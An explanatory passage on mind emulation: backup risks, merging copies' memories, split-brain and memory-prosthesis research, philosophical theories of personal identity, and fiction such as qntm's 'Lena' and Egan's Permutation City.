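Storing copies of a mind in three places protects it against fire but gives thieves more chances to steal one. A stolen backup contains everything needed to run the person, who might never learn of the theft. Hanson lists torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments among the reasons ems would fear this theft, and Bostrom and Shulman compare it to kidnapping. Encryption would help, but the backup would be useless if the owner lost the key. The owner could split the key so that any three of five trusted people could unlock the file, but those three could also restore the owner without permission.

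Some people will not want to be restored. A reader of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* asked in a comment whether the police could override a "Do Not Restore" order, perhaps one made for religious reasons, if they thought the person who made it was a murder victim, a witness or a suspect. A victim restored from a backup made before the murder couldn't describe it, although she might know who had threatened her. Restoring her for questioning would also create a person who had asked not to exist.

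An operator might restore someone who isn't dead. If a network failure cut off a distant computer, the people outside might assume it was destroyed and load the backup, then discover a week later that the original was still running. Two people would then have claims to the same home and marriage. Waiting for proof of the loss would prevent this, but it would also delay restoring people who really had died. In an interview with Live Science, Sandberg raised the related question of whether inactive backups should own a share of the original's property.

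Restoration can also be a way to make someone forget. An employer could return a worker to a snapshot made before she discovered a fraud, or before she withdrew her consent to an experiment. The employer could even repeat a request until she agreed. If small random differences gave her a 10 per cent chance of saying yes each time, 20 attempts would produce at least one yes with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

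She would remember only the last attempt. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, which would expose the trick if the employer couldn't alter them. Bostrom and Shulman propose an honest use of forgetting: a digital inspector that searches a private computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the search. They also suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind veto later changes to it. This could protect someone from manipulation, but an earlier self might also veto a change of mind that came from learning something new.

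Finally, an undamaged file may outlast every machine that can run it. The file holds the emulation's state, but the rules for updating that state are in separate software that may need particular chips and licences. NIST advises keeping compatible spare parts, licence keys and printed documents with backups. Spare computers also age, so for a century of storage it would be safer to move the emulation to new software every few years, while people who understand the old version are still available. Each move would change the file, so its old hash could no longer confirm that the mind was intact, and someone would have to run the emulation to check.

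## Sharing and merging memories

Copying would waste less of what each copy learns if memories could move from one emulation to another. A surgeon's spur, or short-lived copy, could pass on a new technique before the spur ended, and someone restored from an old backup could recover the missing months from a copy who had lived through them. No one has moved a specific long-term memory between two brains, even in animals.

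### Why a memory is not a file

A snapshot contains all of a person's memories, but no section of the file contains just one memory. On the usual view, which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces to the psychologist Donald Hebb, memories are stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, and one synapse can help store many memories.

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (Roy, Park and colleagues, 2022) found traces of a single memory in many parts of the brain. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of memory prostheses, puts the number of regions that may hold such traces at about 117.

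An engram is also hard to find in a wiring map. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) describes an electron microscope study of the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories. Neurons that had been active while a mouse learned showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, so searching for tightly linked groups of cells would probably miss them. Neurons also keep joining and leaving an engram as the memory settles, according to *Mapping memory at scale*.

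Even a complete list of the right synapses wouldn't be enough to transfer a memory. A memory of a sister's wedding relies on other synapses that represent the sister, and the same changes in a brain that had never met her would mean something else or nothing. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* argues that the same change can also mean different things in two copies that have diverged, because learning changes a network relative to its current state.

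### From an hour apart to strangers

Copies that parted an hour ago are the easiest to merge. Their neurons still match one to one, and the operator has the snapshot that both started from. Subtracting it from each copy gives two lists of changes, which the operator can add together:

merged strengths = snapshot + changes in A + changes in B

This makes sense only for slow variables such as synaptic strengths. Adding two sets of voltages could produce a state no brain would enter, so the merged emulation would have to take its voltages from one copy.

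AI developers already combine artificial neural networks this way. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that both networks must come from the same saved starting point, so that each number in one corresponds to a number in the other. It also helps if the networks have trained separately for only a short time. Crisostomi's *Model Merging* (2026) showed that, under simple conditions, adding two networks' changes after one pass through the training data amounts to a step of training on both tasks at once. With longer training this is only approximately true, because later changes build on earlier ones. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that merged networks tend to be worse at each task than the specialized networks they came from.

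Copies that separated years ago would be harder to merge. Their neurons still correspond, but each copy has built new knowledge on its own earlier changes, and the same childhood memory may by now depend on partly different cells. In an encouraging experiment that Crisostomi describes, researchers copied a partly trained artificial network and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. If they made the copies after an early stage of training, the average of the two worked about as well as either. An adult's brain is well past its early training, so its copies might stay compatible for a long time. However, the networks were learning the same task, while two copies of a person might take up different careers.

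Strangers' neurons don't match at all. Artificial networks trained from different random starting points have a milder form of this problem. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, and just ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Averaging two networks whose neurons are in different orders usually destroys what both had learned. Software can often prevent this by first pairing up neurons that respond alike, but that wouldn't work for strangers' brains, whose neurons have no such partners. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Crisostomi cites, considers the ability to share connection strengths a critical advantage of artificial networks over people, who have to teach one another slowly.

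### An example with four synapses

Suppose one neuron makes a person say hello and fires when the strengths of its active synapses add up to 3 or more. In the snapshot, its four synapses have strengths 1, 1, 3 and 1.

Copy A gets to know a new neighbour, whose face activates synapses 1 and 2. Their strengths add up to only 2, so A learns to greet her by strengthening each synapse by 0.5. Copy B falls out with a colleague, whose face activates synapses 3 and 4. Their strengths add up to 4, so B learns to stop greeting him by weakening each synapse by 1.

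| | Strengths | Neighbour (1 + 2) | Colleague (3 + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 2, silent | 4, hello |
| Copy A | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 1 | 3, hello | 4, hello |
| Copy B | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 2, silent | 2, silent |
| Both changes added | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 0 | 3, hello | 2, silent |

The merged person greets the neighbour and ignores the colleague, so both memories survive. Averaging the two copies would have lost both memories, because it gives strengths of 1.25, 1.25, 2.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2.5 for the neighbour and 3 for the colleague.

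Now suppose the colleague's face activates synapses 2 and 3 instead. Their strengths also add up to 4 in the snapshot, and B again weakens each by 1.

| | Strengths | Neighbour (1 + 2) | Colleague (2 + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 1 | 3, hello | 4.5, hello |
| Copy B | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1, silent | 2, silent |
| Both changes added | 1.5, 0.5, 2, 1 | 2, silent | 2.5, silent |

The merged person remembers the quarrel but no longer greets the neighbour, because the responses to both faces depend on synapse 2, and B weakened it by more than A had strengthened it.

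Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a formula for this kind of damage. For a single cue, it reduces to

damage = ½ × (Δ · x)²

where Δ is the list of changes from the other copy, x marks the synapses that the cue activates, and Δ · x is the total change at those synapses. B's changes do no damage to A's memory in the first case and damage of ½ in the second. A better merging method could avoid it. If the operator started from copy B and added 2 to synapse 1 alone, the strengths would be 3, 0, 2 and 1, and both memories would work.

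If copy A has made friends with a colleague whom copy B now avoids, no method can save both memories with the colleague's face as the only cue, because the same face would have to produce opposite responses. The merged person would need another cue, such as a memory of which copy had which experience.

The formula is exact only if learning doesn't alter the signals that reach the synapses. Learning does alter them in networks with many layers, and it would in a brain too. Störk found that at some depths the simple version's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.4 with actual forgetting. The number of synapses also limits merging. Four synapses can store independent responses to at most four cues, so the longer two copies live apart, the more of their changes will interfere with each other.

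### Sotala and Valpola's three routes

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, proposed connecting minds while they run, so that they would learn to work together. They based the idea on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They thought a link between two people would probably need at least millions of connections. An implant they cited, which let a paralysed person control a robotic hand, had 96 electrodes.

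The most direct way to share memories is to wire two living brains together. Sotala and Valpola expected this to work like a split-brain operation in reverse, producing one mind that knew what both people had known. That mind would have only one stream of attention, so the two people could no longer think about different things at the same time. If surgeons later cut the link, neither person could retrieve anything stored in the other's brain.

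They preferred to use an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex. Each person would spend days, months or even years getting used to one, and could then connect it to other people's. This assumes that the whole cortex works in roughly the same way and can move memories from one area to another. As evidence, they cited people who learned to see, to a limited extent, through a device that turned images into patterns of mild electrical stimulation on the tongue. They also assumed that scientists already had a fairly good understanding of how the cortex produces attention, which now looks optimistic. A standard interface would make large groups practical, because 100 people would each learn one interface instead of adapting to one another in 4,950 pairs.

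Full emulation is their third route. If one computer ran both Albert's brain and Bob's, adding a connection between them would be no different from adding one within Albert's. Sotala and Valpola called this a fairly straightforward problem in computer science. The data rate does look manageable. If each of 250 million fibres carried five spikes a second, and identifying the fibre took 28 bits per spike, the link would carry

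250 million × 5 × 28 = 35 billion bits a second

A one-terabit link could carry 28 times that much. But someone would still have to decide which neurons to connect, and both brains would have to learn what the new signals meant.

Two minds could also share memories without sharing attention. A brain normally has one conscious train of thought because competing patterns of activity suppress each other. Sotala and Valpola suggested that an exocortex could keep two patterns apart while both changed the same synapses. Each train of thought would then remember what the other had learned. For copies of one person, this would mean running two sets of neural activity on one set of synaptic strengths. AI developers do something similar when they train one network on many machines and keep pooling the changes. Each copy of the person would build on the other's latest changes, so conflicts would show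 up early instead of after years apart.

### What split-brain patients show

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. In a classic test, one of these patients sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. Neither half of the brain combines the words into "hot dog". The left half, which controls speech, reports only "dog", while the right half, which controls the left hand, draws a fire.

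In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of his. In one test, the researchers touched a finger and asked the patient to indicate the same place on the opposite hand. BT was right 10 times out of 10. The others scored 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, although they did well when they could answer with the hand that had been touched. One woman insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, yet she could use that hand to show exactly where it had been touched.

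BT showed no signs of disconnection on any test, so two minds might need far fewer than 200 million fibres to work as one. But unlike two strangers' brains, the halves of his brain had worked together for 22 years before the operation, and they had another six years to adjust before the tests. Some similar patients tested sooner after surgery did show deficits, which suggests that rerouting signals through a small link takes time.

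This evidence is limited to the behaviour of four patients, and some tests had three trials or fewer. Sotala and Valpola wrote that splitting a brain creates two conscious minds, but researchers still disagree about how divided these patients are. One of the three patients with a complete cut could follow spoken instructions and copy patterns with either hand.

### Memory prostheses and transplanted memories

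In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. They recorded each patient's neurons during a picture-matching task and derived a firing pattern for each of five categories, such as animals and tools. They later played a category's pattern back through the electrodes while the patient looked at new pictures from that category, then tested whether the patient recognised them.

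Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements were almost twice as common as declines. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9 per cent of combinations changed, with more than four improvements for each decline. The stimulation patterns helped some patients remember pictures they were looking at, but didn't give anyone a memory of a picture they hadn't seen. Each pattern came from the patient's own brain. Copies of one person could probably exchange such patterns soon after they diverged, but strangers probably couldn't.

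An earlier trial in eight patients reported an improvement of about 35 per cent. Mo and colleagues warn against generalising from groups this small. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another recent review, calls the field "still largely exploratory".

Rats have come closer to sharing a memory. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues trained "donor" rats to remember which of two levers they had just pressed and then choose the other one. Five "recipient" rats had learned to use the levers but had never waited more than a few seconds between choices. When a donor's hippocampus produced a strong pattern for one lever, a computer delivered the pattern to a recipient pressing the same lever. The recipients then chose correctly more often after delays of 8 to 16 seconds. In control tests, scrambled or late patterns did not improve their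 choices.

The signal strengthened a choice between two levers for a few seconds, and the recipient was pressing the same lever anyway. It did not carry a lasting memory or the rules of the task. Another 2013 experiment, which Deadwyler and colleagues cite, sent signals between rats' brains at the moment of response, so those signals could have prompted a movement without conveying any memory.

In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, researchers gave sea slugs tail shocks over two days, extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into untrained slugs. A day later, the untrained slugs' withdrawal reflex lasted longer than before. The RNA seems to have made them more sensitive in general, which is much simpler than remembering a particular shock.

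Researchers have also created false memories in rodents. In the best-known experiment, they labelled neurons that were active while a mouse explored a box. They then reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. The mouse later froze in the first box, where it had never been shocked. The method linked a memory the mouse already had to a new fear, so it didn't require reading or writing a whole memory.

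### Reasons to refuse a merger

Planting a false memory in an emulation could be easier still. An operator could show it a convincing fake scene and let it learn in the ordinary way. A later merger would then spread the false memory to people who had never seen the scene. A hash wouldn't reveal the false memory, because the file would be intact. A protected log of where the emulation's sights and sounds came from would be a better check. Sotala and Valpola also worried that someone might build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join an enemy group.

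Privacy is a problem even between friends. A full merger would expose every embarrassing thought, along with secrets that other people had confided. A doctor who merged with a colleague would reveal her patients' histories without their consent. Nobody knows how to separate selected memories from the rest so that a merger could leave them out.

Two people who merge may also discover too late that they want different things. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote their cause, then study it further and find that one favours Lenin and the other Mao. They might want to separate again, but nobody knows whether they could without serious damage. Sharing knowledge without values would avoid some of these conflicts, but it seems doubtful that a brain's knowledge and values can be separated, because knowing about something and caring about it may depend on some of the same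 synapses.

When companies merge, the new company usually takes on the debts of both. The same rule could work for money that Albert and Bob owed before they merged, but not if Albert had promised to work only for one firm and Bob only for its rival. Sotala and Valpola also ask what happens if a merged mind signs a contract and then splits. A cautious lender would make both halves liable in advance. Whether Albert and Bob survive the merger at all depends on one's theory of personal identity.

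### When copies can only talk

If merging is too risky, one copy could relive another's experiences. SelfAwarePatterns suggests recording all of one copy's sensory input and playing it back to the other. The second copy would form its own memories, so nobody would have to edit any synapses. But an hour of experience would take an hour to relive, which would cost $8,000 by the earlier estimate for an emulation running at five times human speed. It might also feel very odd, because the second copy would see its hands move without having decided to move them.

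If copies cannot share or merge memories directly, they must report to one another in words, as people do. If 1,000 spurs each left a two-minute report, their original would need more than 33 hours to hear them all. Other copies could summarise the reports, but each summary would leave something out.

Reports also leave out whatever the speaker doesn't realise is useful. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist whose fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. Each could talk for hours without mentioning the part the other needed. Physical skills are even harder to put into words. The surgeon's spur could describe its new way of closing a wound, but the next copy would still have to practise it.

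## Which copy is the person

Suppose a laboratory destroys Maria's brain while scanning it, then starts two emulations from the scan. Both remember Maria's childhood, and each believes she is Maria. Even if both are conscious, it isn't obvious that either is the woman who was scanned.

"The same" has two meanings here. Two new copies of a novel are the same in that nobody can tell them apart, which philosophers call qualitative identity. Numerical identity is the relation that each thing has to itself and to nothing else, and it obeys a simple rule:

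if Maria = A and Maria = B, then A = B

A and B are two people, since one can have a headache while the other feels fine, so Maria can't be both. There is also no reason to think she is one rather than the other, because the laboratory made them in the same way. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that this also casts doubt on the case of a single copy. If the procedure doesn't carry Maria into a computer when the laboratory performs it twice, it's hard to see why it would when performed once.

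Showing that the emulations are conscious would not settle which copy is the person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin survived.

### Psychological continuity

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view, and 12 per cent the view that identity is a further fact, such as having the same soul. On the psychological view, a later person is Maria if her memories, intentions and character developed from Maria's in the right way. One emulation could meet that condition, but so could two, so supporters usually add that nobody else may meet it at the same time.

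Olson argues that this addition has absurd results. Suppose a harmless scan leaves Maria in bed and starts an emulation of her elsewhere. Two people now continue her psychology, so under this addition neither is Maria, and the scan has ended her existence. The same thing could happen to anyone at any moment without anybody noticing.

"Closest continuer" theories avoid this by choosing whichever later person is most closely related to Maria. She stays in her body if it survives and becomes the emulation if it doesn't. Whether the emulation is Maria therefore depends on what happened to a brain in another room. Parfit (2007) replied in *Persons, bodies, and human beings* that some facts do depend on other people, just as being an only child depends on having no siblings. But this comparison makes identity seem like a label, and few people think of their own survival that way.

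Derek Parfit could accept this because he didn't think identity was what we should care about. His argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) begins with people who live on after losing one hemisphere of the brain. If surgeons destroyed half of Maria's brain and moved the other half into a new body, she would presumably survive. Suppose they instead move each half into a different body, and both patients wake up. Maria can't be both of them. Yet her relation to each patient is exactly what it would have been if the other operation had failed, and the success of the second operation can hardly make the first equivalent to her death.

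Parfit concluded that Maria loses nothing worth having, even though no later person is identical to her. What matters is psychological continuity, the core of what he called relation R, and she can have it with two people at once. Once we know how much of her memory and brain carried over, he thought, whether a survivor is "really" Maria is an empty question.

### Branching identity

Michael Cerullo thinks it is a real question whether someone who falls asleep before a scan will wake up in the computer. He argues that a stream of consciousness can divide, and that it continues in any conscious being that keeps at least half of the original's psychological structure. On his view, if the scan leaves Maria alive, her stream of consciousness continues in both her and the emulation, who then become different people as their experiences diverge.

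He chose "half" because patients remain conscious after losing a hemisphere, and he treats split-brain patients as proof that one stream of consciousness can become two. Researchers still disagree about how divided those patients are, so the split-brain cases are weaker evidence than he suggests.

Cerullo also imagines tiny machines that take over from a person's neurons and hand back control every 30 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to perceive. If the stream of consciousness could continue only in the living brain, people would begin and end within single moments of experience without showing any sign of it. Cerullo finds this absurd, but his opponents believe that a copy is a new person with false memories who notices nothing wrong, so faster switching adds little to what they already accept.

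Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* also uses branching identity to argue against the common reaction that the original's stream of consciousness stays in her own head while an unrelated one begins in the machine. Critics reply that branching identity explains these cases no better than Parfit's view does. The two views have very similar implications, and differ mainly on whether anything remains to be discovered once all the physical and psychological facts are known.

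### Animals, patterns and unbroken processes

Olson starts from the view that we are animals, as we seem to be when we look in a mirror. An animal can replace all its atoms over the years but not all at once, and sending a description of an animal doesn't send the animal. Whether a scan spares the animal or destroys it, the animal stays behind. A person was once an embryo and no computer ever was, so on this view no upload is the person.

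Olson imagines two societies that have the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. A British society wants a replica to question, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. An Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back, to attract tourists. Both must load the same file in the same way. If loading it revives Wittgenstein, the British have no way to make a mere replica. Olson thinks this shows that something is wrong with uploading, whereas Parfit could say that the societies are arguing about a word.

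Other sceptics care more about an unbroken process than about biology. They have to respond to gradual replacement, which appeared earlier as an argument about consciousness. In Chalmers's version, silicon circuits replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If Dave survives each step, he survives the whole replacement. Anyone who denies that he survives must say either that some small step kills him or that he gradually ceases to exist. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. At the limit, the circuits replace the whole brain at once, which is very like a destructive scan.

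One can resist that last step by insisting that the half-replaced brains in between are essential to the person's survival. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* bases this reply on immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier state brings about its later state. During gradual replacement, Dave's partly silicon brain keeps itself going, whereas after a scan a laboratory has to start something new. This gives a principled reason to accept gradual uploading and reject the sudden kind, a position Olson had doubted anyone would take.

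Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. She and Joseph Corabi argue that uploading leaves a gap in a person's existence, and that no material thing can survive such a gap. According to *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021), they think even a slow upload includes a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and a new being begins. Chalmers answers that there is no such moment if circuits replace neurons one at a time, so the two sides seem to be picturing different procedures.

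Schneider argues mainly against what she calls patternism, the idea that a person is a computational pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. Nautilus explains that the idea comes naturally to anyone who thinks of the mind as software. Schneider objects that a person, unlike a pattern, can't exist in two places, so having Maria's pattern isn't enough to be Maria. She told Nautilus that uploading would be "not a route to digital immortality but suicide". Part of her reason was that the upload wouldn't be conscious, which is a separate question.

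Some versions of the process view are too strict because they require unbroken brain activity. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, cites patients who resume their lives after surgeons cool them until brain activity stops. Unless they are all new people, survival can't require unbroken activity, although it may still require the same brain. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Max Hodak, who develops brain interfaces, suggests linking two brains as a way round the problem. A mind might then spread into the second brain before leaving the first, but nobody knows whether it would.

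### Types, tokens and faxes

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tries to give both sides part of what they want. If the word "the" appears 20 times on a page, philosophers call the word a type and each printed instance a token. Walker thinks a person is a type too. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in every copy. On this view, a destructive scan destroys the only token of Maria, but the type continues in her emulations. If the scan spares her, the original has a better claim to be Maria than the emulations do, because she is the same token as well as the same type.

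To show that the type matters more, Walker imagines that a severe stroke tomorrow will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens offer to replace you tonight with a healthy replica, but only one of you can live. Most people he asked wanted the replica to survive. They might have been thinking of their families, so he stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, though it's doubtful that people can follow such an instruction. The answers also come from an informal survey of people he knew.

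Walker needs to explain how much two tokens can differ and still belong to the same type. The first printed *Hamlet* is little more than half as long as the second, and people call both *Hamlet*. There is no similar convention for a woman and a backup of her made 20 years earlier. A bigger difficulty is that if one copy of Maria burns her hand, the other feels nothing, and sharing a type with an uninjured copy doesn't lessen the injured one's pain.

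Goldwater reaches a similar conclusion from fax machines. As a child he wondered why the paper was still there after his father had faxed it. A fax sends only the information, and a machine at the other end prints it on different paper. Uploading also sends only information, so it can move Maria only if she is information, like a novel and unlike a painting. In that case every copy, including the original, has an equal claim to be her. Goldwater doesn't say whether people are information.

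Olson thinks people can't be abstract patterns, because an abstract pattern never changes or does anything, whereas he is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep. Goldwater replies that abstract things can change, as novels do when their authors revise them, and that a person's body could act on the person's behalf.

Goldwater also uses the fax to argue against Chalmers. Replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre does not send a fax to anyone. Gradual replacement is therefore not a slow kind of uploading, and surviving it is no reason to expect to survive uploading. The argument is convincing when the new circuits stay inside Dave's skull, but less so in another version that Chalmers describes, in which a distant computer takes over each neuron's work by radio. Dave's mind then ends up somewhere else without anyone having copied it all at once.

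### Six cases compared

The table applies each view to the same cases. Some verdicts follow from a philosopher's principles and are not ones he has stated.

| Case | Parfit | Cerullo | Olson | Unbroken process | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan, one copy | what matters survives | person survives | person dies | person dies | token dies, type survives |
| Scan that spares the original | what matters continues in both | person continues in both | original only | original only | both are the type, only the original is the old token |
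| Gradual replacement by a computer | what matters survives | person survives | person doesn't move to the computer | disputed | type survives, token unclear |
| Restoration from an old backup | less survives the older the backup | probably survives, as of the backup | new person | new person | type survives in an earlier version |
| Two copies from one donor's template | donor continues in both | donor continues in both | two new people | two new people | two tokens of the donor's type |
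| Merged copies | each partly continues | left open | no human being survives in it | depends on how they merge | unclear |

When someone dies five months after a backup, as in Shriya's case, the restored person continues from the time of the backup, not from the moment of death. The restored person and the one who died are two branches of the person who was backed up, and one branch has ended. Cerullo's general definition covers copies started later, but he also gives a narrower one, limited to copies started at once, to avoid difficult questions about delay.

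A merger reverses the problem at the start of this section. If A and B were each the same person as M, they would have to be the same person as each other, but they were two people. Cerullo sets such cases aside until there is a better theory of consciousness. Mergers are less of a problem for Parfit's view, because M can have much of what mattered to each of them without being identical to either. For Walker, M might resemble the modern editions of *Hamlet* that combine passages from different early printings, and it isn't clear whether M would be the old type or a new one.

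The strictest process view awkwardly implies that an operator who moved an existing emulation to new computers overnight would kill it, even if it woke up on time and noticed nothing.

### Why a copy's word can't settle it

On every view in the table, a faithful copy will sincerely say it survived, because it has the original's memories and beliefs. If the scan leaves the original alive, she will say just as sincerely that she is still in her own body and that nothing seems to have happened.

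A copy could feel unchanged and still be missing a great deal, so the feeling is poor evidence that the copy is complete. Hayworth describes stroke patients who lose awareness of everything on their left and often don't realise it.

Experiments can show how many memories a scan preserves, or whether brain activity stopped during it. Such results could change whether someone thinks a person survives a particular procedure. If scanning lost most of Maria's memories, for example, then under the psychological view, the emulation would not be her. But someone who thinks Maria is an animal and someone who thinks she is a pattern could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether she is dead.

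People's preferences don't settle which copy is the person either. Olson imagines kidnappers who will scan him harmlessly and then torture either him or the emulation. For selfish reasons, he would have them torture the emulation. He infers that uploading doesn't preserve what matters, but admits his reaction might be mistaken.

Hayworth draws the opposite lesson from a similar story. Before a machine duplicates John, he agrees that it makes no difference which John a researcher later pricks with a pin. Afterwards, each John is relieved if the other is chosen. Hayworth calls this illogical and blames instincts that evolved before anyone could copy people. But once there are two Johns, each has a good reason to care more about what happens to him. He will remember events from his own side of the room, and he will feel the pin only if it goes into him.

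Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading as survival once their friends have been through it, and Hayworth predicts that by 2110 nobody will take the doubts seriously. They may be right about what people will believe, but belief in uploading would spread even if uploading killed everyone who tried it. People who think a scan is fatal will refuse it and eventually die, while everyone who accepts will leave behind an emulation that reports success. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) treats identity as partly a social construction, in which case wide acceptance would count for more.

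### Deciding about a scan

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive as a copy. The 2009 survey asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate, and 38 per cent of respondents favoured survival while 31 per cent favoured death. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70 to 12. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, which he considers the safest method.

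That suggests that a healthy person should wait. Suppose Maria has s years left in her body and could expect u years as an emulation. If q is the chance that the procedure works and the emulation is conscious, and p is the chance that it would then be her, a scan gives her more expected life only if

p × q × u > s

With 20 years left, q at 40 per cent and p at 50 per cent, she would need more than 100 years as an emulation. These numbers are invented, and the formula is seriously flawed because a company could use it to justify a scan at almost any odds by promising a long enough life. A sensible person would therefore give more weight to the risk of dying now. Waiting also leaves time for better methods.

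Cerullo prefers a destructive scan because a spared original would eventually die, ending one branch of the person. This seems wrong even if streams of consciousness can divide. The spared original might enjoy 30 more years, and destroying her wouldn't lengthen the emulation's life.

For someone who is about to die anyway, s is close to zero, so the main downside of a scan after death is its price, unless the emulation's life would be bad. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira 2025) gives a dying patient a harder choice, between a scan and a dangerous transplant of the brain into a new body. Someone who thinks a person goes wherever the brain goes has a strong reason to risk the surgery. On the psychological view, it would be reasonable to pick whichever option is more likely to preserve memory and character. Olson's view gives no reason to prefer either, because the animal would stay behind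 in both.

A person could also want an emulation without expecting to be it. Maria might like someone with her memories to bring up her children or finish her book. In that case she only needs to know that it would be a good copy and have a decent life.

People who arrange to have their brains preserved already face this choice, and Chalmers points out that their views on identity should affect the instructions they leave. Nobody can revive a brain fixed with aldehydes, so that method suits someone who would be content to continue as an emulation. Someone who agrees with Olson would do better with freezing without fixatives, even though it damages the brain more, because on Olson's view only reviving the original tissue could bring them back.

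## How fiction has used copied and stored minds

"Lena", a 2021 short story by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about a brain scan. Miguel Acevedo agrees to the scan in 2031, and it becomes the standard template mind, first for research and later for routine work.

Every copy wakes up thinking the scan has just finished, so whoever starts one has to win its cooperation from the beginning. The best way is to lie that the year is 2033, when emulation was new and Acevedo was excited about it. Copies that learn the real Acevedo is dead become dismayed and withdrawn. Most other people's scans wake in panic, and operators have to subdue them using procedures with bland names such as "red-washing", which the story never explains. Acevedo's copies don't need this treatment, which is partly why the template is popular. But when given menial work, they rebel much sooner than copies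 of templates created for such tasks, which stay docile for thousands of subjective hours.

A reader in an online discussion started by stickynotememo, *Lena by qntm (2021)*, found it odd that operators seem to repeat procedures like red-washing every time they start an upload. Operators could instead run the procedures once, save a snapshot of the co-operative copy and start all later copies from that, much as Shulman proposed for emulated workers. The reader explained the oddity by saying that the story is a parable and the technology only has to serve it.

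The template also becomes less useful with age, because the snapshot contains nothing about events after 2031. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, compared the scan to a generative AI model, and language models do have this weakness, since they have little information about software released after their training. An operator could teach a copy about the present and save a new snapshot. But a copy that learned the real date would soon learn what had happened to Acevedo and to the other copies, which would expose the lie used to make it work.

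Acevedo approved about 80 duplicates of his scan for research, but others spread the file without permission, and American courts ruled that he had no right to control it. He came to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted. The story's title alludes to "Lenna", a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Söderberg that engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. Many journals now refuse to print it, according to Communications of the ACM's *In Memory of Lenna*. Unlike the photograph, each copy of Acevedo might have wishes of its own, but nobody asks the copies what they want.

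qntm meant "Lena" as a story about employers who deal with their workers through software and no longer see them as people, and he insisted in a 2022 essay that it isn't about uploading. When readers disagreed, he replied that he was as entitled to an opinion about a story's subject as they were (*I am just a science fiction writer*, 2022).

Research supports the ageing and the problem with consent, but leaves open how long a deceived copy would keep working. The plot depends on Acevedo surviving the scan, which no known method would allow, and on his file being small. Engineers in the story compress it to 6.75 tebibytes without losing anything. That is about a third of a bit for each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses, too little to record even whether each one is strong or weak unless the strengths follow a pattern.

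### A button for ending one's own run

Acevedo's copies can't quit, but the emulated minds in *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), called Copies, have a menu option that shuts them down. International software standards require the option, although the law gives Copies no rights. Almost all Copies are made from people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 per cent of these use it, usually within hours of waking. Every Copy of a healthy person has used it.

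These rates are invented, but the reason they differ is believable. A dying person has little to lose by becoming a Copy, while a healthy person's Copy wakes to find that the original still has his home, money and partner. Paul Durham, who keeps copying himself for experiments, realises too late that he had found the courage for each scan by thinking about the self who would stay outside the simulation.

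The safeguard has two faults. Durham controls the software, so he has the option disabled before he starts his fifth Copy. The option also stops the current run without deleting the snapshot, so Durham has been able to restart his earlier Copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that one would decide to stay. A right to stop would therefore need to cover the snapshot too, and someone other than the operator would have to enforce it.

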